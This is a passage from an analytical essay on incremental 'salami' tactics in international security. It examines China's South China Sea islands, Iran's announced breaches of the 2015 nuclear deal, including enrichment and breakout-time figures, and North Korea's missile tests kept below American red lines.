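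The islands matter more in peacetime than in war. In April 2018 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the nominee to command American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that China could control the South China Sea "in all scenarios short of war with the United States", as The Economist's *Making Mischief* (2018) reported. Davidson had reason to stress the danger because he would soon be asking Congress for ships, but satellite images since early 2017 show Chinese navy and coast guard vessels constantly in the new harbours. A coast guard cutter based at Mischief Reef can reach Philippine fishing boats the same day.

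### What the American responses cost China

In October 2015 an American warship sailed within 12 nautical miles of one of the new islands. A state may claim territorial waters out to that distance. The US Navy has run similar patrols since. They uphold the right that Obama had said he would defend, and they anger Beijing, but they don't make China give up anything it holds. They also help China argue that the Americans are the ones bringing weapons into the area.

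In May 2018, weeks after the missile reports, the United States withdrew China's invitation to the Rim of the Pacific, a large naval exercise off Hawaii. China lost some prestige and a chance to observe other navies up close, a small loss compared with the gain of three air bases. A government can also use this penalty only once per exercise.

The penalties aimed most directly at the construction came in August 2020, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American goods to 24 Chinese companies that it said had helped build the islands, and the State Department restricted visas for people involved. The companies presumably had to replace some American parts. But China had finished the Spratly landfill about four years earlier, so the penalties could discourage only future building, and China resumed dredging in the Paracels in 2025.

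All three responses came after China had built the land. The easiest required almost nothing of Washington, while anything strong enough to make China leave would have risked a war. Kennedy's advisers faced the same choice between easy responses and dangerous ones over Berlin.

### Scarborough Shoal, 2016

Scarborough Shoal is a ring of rocks and coral about 240 kilometres west of Luzon, the main Philippine island. Chinese ships have controlled it since a standoff with the Philippines in 2012. In early 2016 American and Philippine planners feared that China was about to build a base there, which would have completed a triangle with its bases in the Spratlys and the Paracels. However, Asia Sentinel's *China to Take Scarborough Shoal Next?* (2016) found no physical evidence of dredging.

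That March, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Mother Jones (2016), Obama privately warned Xi of serious consequences if China reclaimed land at the shoal. China then withdrew its ships from the area, and it has not built an island there since. The Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *Successful Signaling at Scarborough Shoal?* offers the hypothesis that American actions may have deterred the reclamation.

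It is an attractive explanation because Obama's warning was more specific and came earlier than Washington's objections in the Spratlys. He named an act that China would either commit or not, and he did so before China had dumped any sand, so China could back down without giving up land it had already built.

But the comparison can't prove that the warning worked. A former official quoted in the same report said the Americans had concluded that the Chinese armed forces were advocating action, which did not necessarily mean Xi had decided anything. If he had not decided to act, there was nothing to deter. NDTV's *Despite Washington's Warning, New Chinese Vessels Spotted in South China Sea* reported that Chinese ships had also returned in numbers by September, when the Philippine defence secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, said he had photographs of ten vessels within a mile of the shoal.

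A change in Philippine politics may instead explain the lack of construction at Scarborough Shoal. Rodrigo Duterte became president in mid-2016 and turned towards Beijing, and the Inquirer's *Warming of ties slows Beijing's Panatag Shoal plan*, which uses the Philippine name for the shoal, attributed it to better relations. Duterte's foreign minister later said that Xi had promised Duterte not to build there, according to International Business Times' *Xi Jinping promised Duterte China will not build on Scarborough Shoal*. Lorenzana was unconvinced, and said "If we allow them, they will build" in The Maritime Executive's *China May Build Base at Scarborough Shoal*.

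Duterte left office in 2022 and relations soured under his successor, yet China still built nothing at the shoal for about three years, which suggests that friendship was not the whole explanation. The American warning could explain this restraint, but China may equally well have been content to control the shoal with ships. Scarborough also differed from the Spratlys in ways that would have mattered without any warning. China already had outposts in the Spratlys when it began dredging, whereas Scarborough was uninhabited and close to Manila, the capital of an American treaty ally. Washington probably warned Xi about the place where he already expected the most trouble.

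### A floating platform

Since October 2025 the Philippine government has found eight buoys, antennas and other structures at Scarborough Shoal, also known in the Philippines as Bajo de Masinloc. The largest is a floating platform, which first appeared in satellite images on 25 May 2026. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese floating structure moved inside Bajo de Masinloc, says PCG* (2026) reports that a Philippine aircraft confirmed the platform near the lagoon entrance on 26 May. The article also reports that on 30 May another crew saw six people aboard and a new antenna on a rock, that a Chinese fighter intercepted their plane, and that the platform moved into the lagoon the next day.

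Manila protested formally on 9 June. Beijing replied that any activity there, including scientific research, was its sovereign right. The Associated Press' *The Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on the disputed South China Sea* (2026) reports that General Romeo Brawner, the chief of the Philippine armed forces, said the military would not again allow a small structure to grow into an artificial island, though he did not say at what size he would act.

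A raft with six people on it falls outside the warning Obama reportedly gave, because it is not reclaimed land. Nor is it an armed attack on Philippine forces, ships or aircraft, which would oblige the United States to help defend them. If China intends to build, the raft lets it test the reaction with something it can still tow away.

### Vietnam's islands and a new one for China

Vietnam has been building quickly since 2021. By spring 2026 it had created about 2,771 acres of land in the Spratlys, 534 of them in the previous year, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Keeping Score*. The same group's *Scaling Up* put China's Spratly total at over 3,500 acres in 2025, so Vietnam has created nearly four-fifths as much. Vietnam now has 15 harbours there, 11 of them built since 2021. Barque Canada Reef, its largest base, is long enough for a 3,000-metre runway and has a navigation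 beacon like those at China's airstrips.

Unlike the defender in Fearon's model, Vietnam has been able to take slices of its own. It builds on reefs it already holds, so it recovers nothing from China, and its construction is as permanent as China's. This construction also weakens any general rule against building in disputed waters. The United States would now have to apply such a rule to Vietnam, a country it has been seeking closer ties with.

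China returned to island-building in October 2025, at Antelope Reef in the Paracels. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Antelope Reef Could Now Be the Largest Island in the South* estimated that it had made about 1,490 acres there by early 2026, compared with 1,504 at Mischief Reef, its largest island until then. A later measurement, reported in PortNews' *China completes 1,458-acre island reclamation with deep-water harbour in South China Sea*, put the finished landfill at 1,458 acres. By either figure, China made about half as much land on one reef in under a year as it had made in all the Spratlys by June 2015.

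Radio Free Asia's *Vietnam protests China's development of disputed reef in South China Sea* (2026) reported that Vietnam called the work illegal in March 2026. Other governments in the region have said little. China already had an air base on Woody Island, so the Initiative expects the new island to add only modestly to China's strength. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the construction was necessary to improve living and working conditions and help the local economy.

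By August crews were digging the foundations of what looked like a large hangar beside the likely runway, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Is a New Chinese Runway Taking Flight at Antelope Reef?*. The Straits Times' *China bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* reports that the runway is nearly three kilometres long and should be in use by mid-2027.

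## Announced and reversible breaches: Iran and the nuclear deal, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, Iran went past the limits of a nuclear agreement in a series of steps. It told international inspectors about most of them beforehand and promised to undo them if it got relief from American sanctions. China, by contrast, called its islands civilian works while it was building them, and nobody has a practical way to remove them now.

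### What the deal limited

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas. Most reactor fuel needs less than 5 percent and a weapon needs around 90 percent, but the same machines can produce both. An agreement that allows a civilian programme therefore has to set numerical limits, which a state can exceed by small amounts.

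Iran reached such an agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the text, whose formal name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In return for relief from nuclear-related sanctions, Iran accepted these limits:

- It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium, also for 15 years.
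- It would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its main plant, Natanz, for ten years, all of them its oldest model, the IR-1. It could test newer models as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them.
- It would not enrich at all for 15 years at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, though 1,044 centrifuges could stay there.

To reach these numbers, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, wider access than Iran's basic agreement with the agency does.

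On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced the United States would leave the deal. He restored American sanctions as the core of a "maximum pressure" campaign, a term used in *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), a paper from JINSA, a Washington think tank critical of the deal. Iran kept complying for a year while the remaining parties failed to make up for the damage to its economy. On 8 May 2019 Iran announced it would stop observing some of the deal's limits.

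### Eight steps in two years

The first half of this table comes mainly from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), and the second half from the agency's 2021 reports, including one with the same title.

| Notice from Iran | Date in IAEA reports | What changed | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | 1 July 2019 | Stockpile reaches 205.0 kg of uranium | 202.8 kg |
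| 7 July 2019 | 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to about 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| 5 September 2019 | 25 September 2019 | Advanced centrifuges accumulate enriched uranium, or stand ready to | No accumulation from research |
| 5 November 2019 | 9 November 2019 | Enrichment at Fordow | None |
| 5 January 2020 | No change seen by early March | Iran renounces its last operational limit, on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 at Natanz |
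| 31 December 2020 | 4 January 2021 | Enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow | 3.67 percent, and none at Fordow |
| 15 February 2021 | 23 February 2021 | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol and other extra monitoring | Both required |
| 13 April 2021 | 17 April 2021 | Enrichment to 60 percent at Natanz | 3.67 percent |

The first five notices came 60 or 61 days apart, and each interval gave the remaining parties another deadline. Al-Monitor (2019) reported that when Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, it called this the fourth step in reducing its commitments and said the reductions would last until those parties compensated it for American sanctions. Iran also raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 20 percent a year and a half before it did so. In July 2019 a spokesman for its atomic energy organisation said that uranium enriched to that level was not needed yet but that Iran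 would produce it if it wanted to, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2019).

The formal notices gave much less warning. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), Iran updated its paperwork for Natanz one day before inspectors confirmed the higher enrichment level. The IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019) records that Iran asked for inspectors to be at Fordow the following day, when they saw that a cylinder of uranium gas had arrived from Natanz. A day was too short to negotiate anything, so the notice mainly ensured that other governments would learn about the step from inspectors rather than from their own spies.

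Announcing each step is unusual in salami tactics. In South Ossetia nobody would admit to marking the trees, and the confusion made a response harder. Iran gave up that advantage because its breaches could put pressure on the other side only if the other side knew about them.

### A right to breach in part

Iran also claimed that the deal allowed these steps. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called passing the stockpile limit "our right reserved in the nuclear deal", according to RFE/RL's *UN Watchdog Verifies Iran Exceeded Cap On Uranium Stockpile* (2019). Iran's May 2019 announcement cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal.

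In paragraph 26 of the deal, the American administration promised not to reimpose the sanctions it had lifted, and Iran stated that it would treat such a move as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 lets any participant do the same if it takes a complaint through the deal's dispute procedure and the complaint is not resolved to its satisfaction. Paragraph 26 is a weaker basis than Iran made it sound, since it records Iran's position but not the others' agreement to it. But Washington had plainly reimposed the sanctions, as Iran had warned it not to.

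The words "in part" suited salami tactics because they let Iran drop one limit at a time and still claim to be inside the agreement. A clause that allowed only complete withdrawal would have forced it to choose between keeping every limit and leaving. The words also make it harder to say who was the challenger. Compared with the deal as it stood in early 2018, the United States took the first and largest slice, and Iran was responding. The European governments had kept their own promises to lift sanctions, so for them the Iranian breaches were a new loss.

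### Why the steps were unequal

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb. It depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has, how highly enriched that uranium is, and how many centrifuges the state can run.

The percentages give a poor idea of how close a state is, because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, nearly all of which ends up as waste, and the centrifuges have to process all of it at the start. Engineers measure the effort in separative work. To make P kilograms of product at concentration p from F kilograms of feed at concentration f, leaving W kilograms of waste at concentration w, the work is

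P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

The table applies this formula with waste at 0.3 percent.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 100 percent |
| 3.67 percent | 27 kg | 36 percent |
| 4.5 percent | 21 kg | 31 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 10 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 2 percent |

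The figure for 20 percent agrees with the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, which estimates that a state at that level has done about 90 percent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran's step to 4.5 percent in July 2019 cut the remaining work by only about an eighth. The step to 20 percent cut what was left by more than two-thirds, and the step to 60 percent cut the rest by about three-quarters. These savings apply only to uranium that Iran has enriched that far, so a new level matters little until Iran has a lot of uranium enriched to it.

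Published estimates of breakout time follow this pattern only loosely. Before the first interim agreement of 2013 it was two to three months, and under the deal it was about a year. In September 2019, after the first two steps, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (Albright and Stricker, 2019) found that it had fallen by half a month. JINSA put it at roughly four months a year later, and the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that published the 2019 analysis, put it at about three months in 2021, as The Iran Primer reports. Because these groups make different assumptions, for instance about how fast Iran could install more centrifuges, a difference of one month between their estimates means little. CSIS's *The Other Sides of Renegotiating the JCPOA Iran Nuclear Agreement* notes that there was no official American estimate.

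The fall in estimated breakout time from nearly a year to about four months is too large to be explained by differences in method. Most of it came between September 2019 and September 2020, when Iran announced only three steps, the last of which changed nothing that inspectors could see at first. The stockpile of enriched uranium grew during those months. Iran was 2.2 kilograms over the limit on 1 July 2019. It held 372.3 kilograms by November, according to MTV Lebanon's *Iran launches nuclear enrichment at underground Fordow plant, IAEA confirms*, and 1,020.9 kilograms by 19 February 2020, about five times the limit. Someone counting crossed thresholds would have counted the stockpile breach only once, in July 2019, when the excess hardly mattered.

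The fifth step, by contrast, was a dramatic announcement followed by little immediate change. In February 2020 Iran was still using no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. It did not begin feeding uranium into advanced machines there until November 2020, according to the IAEA's *Iran Feeds Advanced Centrifuges with Uranium* (2020).

Breakout time also doesn't measure everything Iran gained. By late January 2020 all 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow were enriching, about a fifth as many as at Natanz, and the mountain above them made them much harder to bomb. The cut in monitoring in February 2021 did not speed up enrichment, but it made other governments less likely to notice a dash for a bomb. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) estimated that inspectors could probably give warning unless breakout time shrank to about three or four months. It had shrunk that far by early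 2021, so the same cut in monitoring would have done less harm in 2019.

### How much Iran could undo

In January 2020 the Government of Iran's *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (2020) offered a return to the limits if sanctions ended and Iran received the benefits of the deal. Much of this was technically possible, since Iran could dilute enriched uranium or ship it abroad, and put centrifuges back into storage under seal. In February 2021 the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* (2021) described the breaches as largely reversible within three months, but warned that those planned for 2021 would give Iran knowledge it could not unlearn.

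Albright and Stricker (2019), in *Iran Commits Multiple Violations of the Nuclear Deal, Several Non-Reversible*, had raised a similar objection more than a year earlier. JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) estimated that restoring the deal on its old terms, with Iran in full compliance and its advanced centrifuges in storage, would give a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months, only about half the original year. JINSA did not want the deal restored, but its reasoning seems sound, since Iran could take the better machines out of storage.

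Centrifuge research probably attracted the least public attention of Iran's steps in 2019, but it was among the hardest to reverse because engineers kept what they learned. Iran could move from 5 to 20 percent enrichment and back quickly. Its atomic energy spokesman said the switch to 20 percent took 12 hours, according to *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021), a report from the state news agency IRNA. He noted that Iran had first enriched to that level in 2010. Its engineers kept the skill through five years under the deal, although the material was removed.

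### The European response

Britain, France and Germany, the three European parties to the deal, first tried to give Iran a reason to stop its breaches. Iran Watch records that in July 2019 the EU's foreign policy chief urged a return to "full compliance", and that Europe was setting up a payment mechanism to help companies trade with Iran despite American sanctions. The mechanism did not restore the trade Iran had lost.

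On 14 January 2020, nine days after the fifth step, the three governments took their complaint to the Joint Commission, the deal's body for settling disputes. This began the process set out in paragraph 36, which gives the commission, ministers and an advisory panel up to 35 days to resolve a complaint, unless everyone agrees to extend the deadline. If they fail, the complaining state can notify the UN Security Council, which has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place. Without such a resolution the old UN sanctions return, so a Russian or Chinese veto could not stop them.

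The Europeans never sent that notification in these years. An obvious reason is that the clause would have restored every UN sanction that the deal had ended, whereas Iran had 2.2 kilograms too much uranium when it first crossed a limit. Iran had also stated in paragraph 37 that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so the notification could have ended the inspections as well. Paragraph 36 also allowed a smaller response, in which the Europeans would suspend some of their own commitments, but American sanctions already kept most of their companies away, so they had little trade left to withhold.

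Restoring sanctions also took longer than the interval between Iran's steps. The process allowed 35 days for the dispute and 30 for the Security Council, so a complaint filed on the day of one step would have brought back sanctions about five days after the next.

The United States tried to invoke the snapback clause in August 2020, but most members of the Security Council held that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Joe Biden then won the presidency promising to return to the deal, which gave the Europeans another reason to wait when Iran took larger steps in 2021.

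### Bargaining or preparing a weapon

Many supporters of the deal saw the breaches as a way to get sanctions lifted. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the Nuclear Deal with Iran Benefits U.S. Nonproliferation Priorities* describes the early breaches as carefully calibrated, open to inspectors and largely reversible. A government rushing to build a bomb would hardly have invited inspectors to watch. Even the Trump administration described the 20 percent step as a form of bargaining when it called it "nuclear extortion", according to SpaceWar.

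Critics saw Iran as moving towards a weapon whenever the risks allowed. FDD's *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024), a timeline from a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, links the escalation to weakening American pressure. Iran passed its law ordering faster enrichment in December 2020, a month after Biden's election, and began enriching to 60 percent while talks were under way. Inspectors had also found processed uranium particles at a site Iran had never declared, which does not fit an open bargaining campaign. But weakening pressure explains the first year badly, because all of the first five steps came while maximum pressure was in force.

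The steps after November 2020 can also be explained as responses to attacks. On 27 November Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, was assassinated, and parliament then passed the law. On 11 April 2021 an attack that CSIS attributes to Israel damaged Natanz. Two days later Iran gave notice that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, which President Hassan Rouhani called a response, IRNA reported. The Iran Primer dates the end of "incremental and calibrated" breaches to Fakhrizadeh's killing. The killing was not quite so clear a dividing line, because Iran had started using advanced centrifuges in the main plant two weeks earlier. The IAEA (2021) also reported that Iran had told inspectors on 2 November about modifying rooms for research on a new reactor fuel. This research involved uranium metal, which the deal banned for 15 years and which can also be used in a weapon.

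The law also moved decisions about the steps from the government to parliament. Rouhani's government had chosen the first five steps and could have stopped, but in 2021 it was carrying out parliament's orders, sometimes reluctantly. Two days before the cut in monitoring took effect, the government agreed with the IAEA (2021) that the agency could continue some of its work. Its offer to reverse everything was less credible because it no longer controlled the programme. The steps also came faster. The IAEA's director general issued 11 extra reports on Iran in about three months, compared with six in the second half of 2019.

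The evidence favours bargaining as Iran's main motive up to January 2020 and is much more mixed after that. Bargaining also overlaps with wanting the option of a bomb, because enriched uranium gives a state leverage only by bringing it closer to a weapon. A state with either motive would therefore build up the same stockpile. The two would differ in how they responded to a fair offer, but this was never tested because nobody lifted the sanctions.

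### After 2021

Six rounds of talks between April and June 2021 did not restore the deal, and neither did later talks. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in. *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began.

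The Europeans brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, after Iran had failed to open direct talks with Washington, cooperate fully with inspectors or account for the stockpile. The clause that allowed them to do so was due to expire that October, ten years after the deal took effect. Iran then declared the deal over, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026).

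The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) shows that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in mid-November. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says inspections of the bombed sites cannot resume while it is under American military threat, and it refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. Diluting the 60 percent uranium is still technically simple, but the IAEA cannot verify where that uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

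## Missile tests graded by range: North Korea

Each of Iran's steps went past a limit that the other parties to the deal wanted it to keep. North Korea has had more room to break the rules because American presidents have reacted strongly mainly to missiles that could reach American cities, although the UN Security Council forbids it to launch ballistic missiles of any range. It has launched well over a hundred shorter-range missiles since 2019.

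### What each rule forbids

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target along an arc, while a cruise missile flies under power all the way. By the usual American classification, short-range ballistic missiles fly up to 1,000 kilometres, medium-range ones up to 3,000, intermediate-range ones up to 5,500, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) farther. A short-range missile launched from North Korea can hit anywhere in South Korea and parts of Japan, but only an ICBM can reach the American mainland.

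Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, demanded that the country launch no more ballistic missiles and made no exception for short ranges. The ban does not cover cruise missiles, so North Korea broke no resolution when it fired two in March 2021, as the Heritage Foundation noted.

Researchers who count launches also have to choose a threshold. NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database* includes only missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The table below instead counts the missiles in a CSIS list of launches, which has no such minimum but omits rocket artillery and ground tests of engines. The totals exclude a space launch in 2016 and 23 anti-aircraft missiles in 2022.

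| Year | Intercontinental | Intermediate-range | Other ballistic | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 2017 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 6 | at least 3 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2022 | 5 | 2 | 63 | 6 |

These totals are probably a little low because the list has no entry for 31 July or 2 August 2019. Good Morning America reported that North Korea fired what American and South Korean officials believed were short-range ballistic missiles on both dates.

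### The first intercontinental missiles

In his New Year's speech for 2017, Kim Jong Un said that North Korea was close to testing its first ICBM. Donald Trump, then president-elect, answered on Twitter, "It won't happen!" In February North Korea launched a shorter-range missile while Trump was hosting the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Abe called the launch intolerable. Trump said only that the United States stood behind Japan. The Cipher Brief described this response as muted by his earlier standard.

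North Korea launched an ICBM on 4 July 2017, another on 28 July and a third, of a larger type, on 28 November. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which China and Russia voted for. In August it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron and seafood, and in December, in Resolution 2397, it capped the country's imports of refined fuel at 500,000 barrels a year. The December resolution also set a threshold by range. The Council would restrict North Korea's oil further if it tested another nuclear weapon or launched another ICBM, or a missile that helped to develop one, but it made no such commitment about short-range missiles.

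These tests were not salami tactics, because North Korea went from intermediate-range flights in April to an ICBM in July, despite an explicit warning, and drew some of the heaviest sanctions it had ever faced.

### A promise that covered only long ranges

Before his summit with Trump in Singapore in June 2018, Kim declared a moratorium on nuclear and long-range missile tests, which Town (2023) described to the US Senate as one of several unilateral steps to encourage diplomacy. For more than 17 months North Korea launched no missiles of any kind. On 4 and 9 May 2019, after a second summit, in Hanoi, collapsed, it fired three short-range missiles of a new type, the KN-23.

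American officials disagreed about what rule applied. John Bolton, the national security adviser, said the launches violated Security Council resolutions. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the moratorium had been about intercontinental systems, "the ones that threaten the United States", according to DW's *Trump unfazed by N. Korea missile launches*. Trump called the missiles "small weapons" (Asia News Network, 2019). By the end of July even Bolton pointed out that the launches didn't break Kim's pledge about ICBMs. This was consistent with his earlier statement, but the pledge was a much narrower rule than the resolutions.

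Trump then made clear that his concern was limited. He said that many countries had such missiles and that the two Koreas "have their disputes", Malaysiakini reported. On 1 August he said of his meetings with Kim, "Short-range missiles, we never discussed that", according to The Washington Times (2019). VOA Cambodia reported that he conceded the tests might breach UN resolutions, but he attached no consequence to a breach.

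The United States, as the defender, announced on television how far North Korea could go, which a challenger usually has to find out by probing. From May 2019 to the end of 2021, North Korea launched 32 ballistic missiles, none of them intermediate-range or intercontinental.

Washington gained something by tolerating these launches. North Korea had flown three ICBMs in five months, and it then flew none for more than four years. But other countries bore most of the burden. PBS reported that the launches caused alarm in Japan. The missiles that Pompeo left out of his definition could also reach about 28,000 American troops in South Korea and some of the 54,000 in Japan. The abstract of *Downplaying North Korea's Missile Tests Carries Political and Strategic Risks*, from CISSM at the University of Maryland, suggested at the time that Trump might be trying to protect diplomacy, but warned that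 he was letting North Korea make strategic and political gains.

U.S. tolerance of short-range tests outlasted Trump's first term. In March 2021, North Korea fired two short-range ballistic missiles four days after launching cruise missiles that President Joe Biden had brushed off. Stratfor judged that such tests let Pyongyang develop important weapons without uniting other governments against it.

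### What the short flights were worth

North Korea flew three new short-range missiles for the first time in 2019, the KN-23 in May and the KN-24 and KN-25 in August. That summer, analysts said the launches were helping North Korea make its missiles harder to detect.

After seven years of testing, North Korea can fire the KN-25 in large salvos. According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), the missile has made up the bulk of launches over the past two years. It can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. In February 2026 the factory presented Kim with 50 new launchers, which together hold 250 missiles, and on 14 March twelve launchers fired one missile each in a single drill. A salvo of this size could overwhelm missile defences and hit the airbases from which South Korea and the United States would fight. State media claimed that a new guidance system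 resists outside interference. If the system works without satellite signals, jamming would not stop the missile, but it is probably less accurate.

It is less clear how much the short flights helped North Korea develop ICBMs. The KN-23 burns solid fuel, which can be stored inside the missile, so crews can launch it with little warning. North Korea flew its first solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023. But an ICBM needs much larger motors and a warhead that survives re-entry at far higher speed, and a flight of a few hundred kilometres tests neither.

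South Korea and Japan still protest launches in nearly the same terms each time. On 4 January 2026 North Korea fired at least two missiles about 900 kilometres into the sea. Seoul held an emergency meeting and called the launch a provocation that violated UN resolutions. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said such launches "threaten the peace and security" of his country. The American command in the region said it saw no immediate threat to Americans or their allies, according to News' *North Korea fires new year's 1st ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026). In September Seoul responded to another launch of several missiles with an emergency meeting and a similar statement, as The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae denounces NK missile launch as violation of UNSC resolution* (2026) reports. Like Taiwan's daily flight reports, the protests maintain the legal objection without making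 the next launch less likely.

### Eight weeks in 2022

North Korea carried out seven missile tests in January 2022, more than in any earlier month, according to the Open Nuclear Network. The last, on 30 January, was of an intermediate-range Hwasong-12 and ended a four-year pause in major tests. North Korea described its missile launches on 26 February and 4 March as work on reconnaissance satellites, but American officials concluded that both had tested parts of a new ICBM at less than full range. An ICBM launch on 16 March failed, and another on 24 March succeeded.

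This series of launches is the closest the missile programme has come to textbook salami tactics. Each launch went a little beyond the one before, and the two in the middle had a civilian explanation, as did the medical flights to China's new runways. But the last launch openly crossed the line the Council had drawn in 2017.

North Korea has fired even its ICBMs steeply upwards so that they come down in nearby seas, and has therefore not fully shown that they can reach full range or survive re-entry on a normal path, according to Pacific Forum's *When North Korea can strike America* (2026). It could still take the further step of a full-range flight over the Pacific.

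### The Council stops acting

Under Resolution 2397, the Council was supposed to cut North Korea's oil imports after the ICBM launch of March 2022. The United States drafted a resolution to do so, and on 26 May, a day after another ICBM launch, 13 of the 15 members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions.

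The short-range launches probably did little to cause this split. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month before the ICBM flight of 24 March, and relations between Washington and Beijing were poor. Salami tactics can explain how a defender gets used to small breaches, but the ICBM flight was a large breach, and the threat failed because two of the states needed to carry it out no longer wanted to.

Russia has since become a customer for North Korean ammunition. Cha and Kim, in *North Korea Warns with Fifth ICBM Test*, raised the possibility that Moscow was paying with missile and satellite technology, which it had historically been reluctant to share. Daniel Pinkston of Troy University told the Spanish news agency EFE that the sanctions regime was effectively dead (Valdés 2026, *Pionyang conmemora su 'Día del Misil' en un año de más ensayos*).

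### Below Trump's line again

North Korea launched 31 ballistic missiles in 2023, 41 in 2024 and about 15 in 2025, according to 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026). Only one of the 2024 missiles, a solid-fuel Hwasong-19, was an ICBM, and none of the 2025 missiles were.

Launches picked up again in 2026. Japan's defence ministry counted 12 days with ballistic missile launches by 29 October, compared with four in all of 2025. Victor Cha and Andy Lim of CSIS counted 34 launch events in the first 21 months of Trump's second term, twice as many as in the same part of his first. They suggest that Kim may be testing Trump's red lines, which they describe as ICBM tests, nuclear tests and lethal attacks (*N. Korea may be testing Trump's red lines with increased missile launches*, The Korea Times, 2026).

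North Korea's launches have doubled, but its missiles now fly shorter distances. The older CSIS list has 16 missile launches for the same months of Trump's first term, all in 2017. Three were ICBMs and six were intermediate-range. The missiles North Korea fired on 4 November 2026 flew less than 300 kilometres, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026). That is below the range a missile needs to qualify for the CNS database.

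North Korea has continued its ICBM work through ground tests. In March 2026 it announced that it had fired an ICBM-class solid-fuel motor on a test stand. Satellite images suggest that it tested another long-range engine in November, around the time Trump was in China and proposing to meet Kim, according to *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (Zwirko, 2026). Ground tests let engineers measure a motor's thrust and burn time without the launch that Trump objects to. They still break the UN rule, which covers all activity related to ballistic missiles.

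Washington may be ready to accept this arrangement formally. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials considered asking North Korea only to limit nuclear and missile tests, without demanding that it give up its weapons. The White House said its position on denuclearization had not changed.

### Engineering or slicing

North Korea calls its missiles self-defence, and much of its testing looks like an ordinary weapons programme. In January 2021 Kim published a five-year list of weapons that included hypersonic warheads, solid-fuel ICBMs and spy satellites, according to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea*. North Korea tested what it called a hypersonic missile that September, and in 2023 it tested a solid-fuel ICBM and put a satellite into orbit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Missile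 Launch Activity* (2023) puts the failure rate at about half of launches before 1994 and roughly 15 percent since 2011. One would expect such a drop if engineers were learning from the tests.

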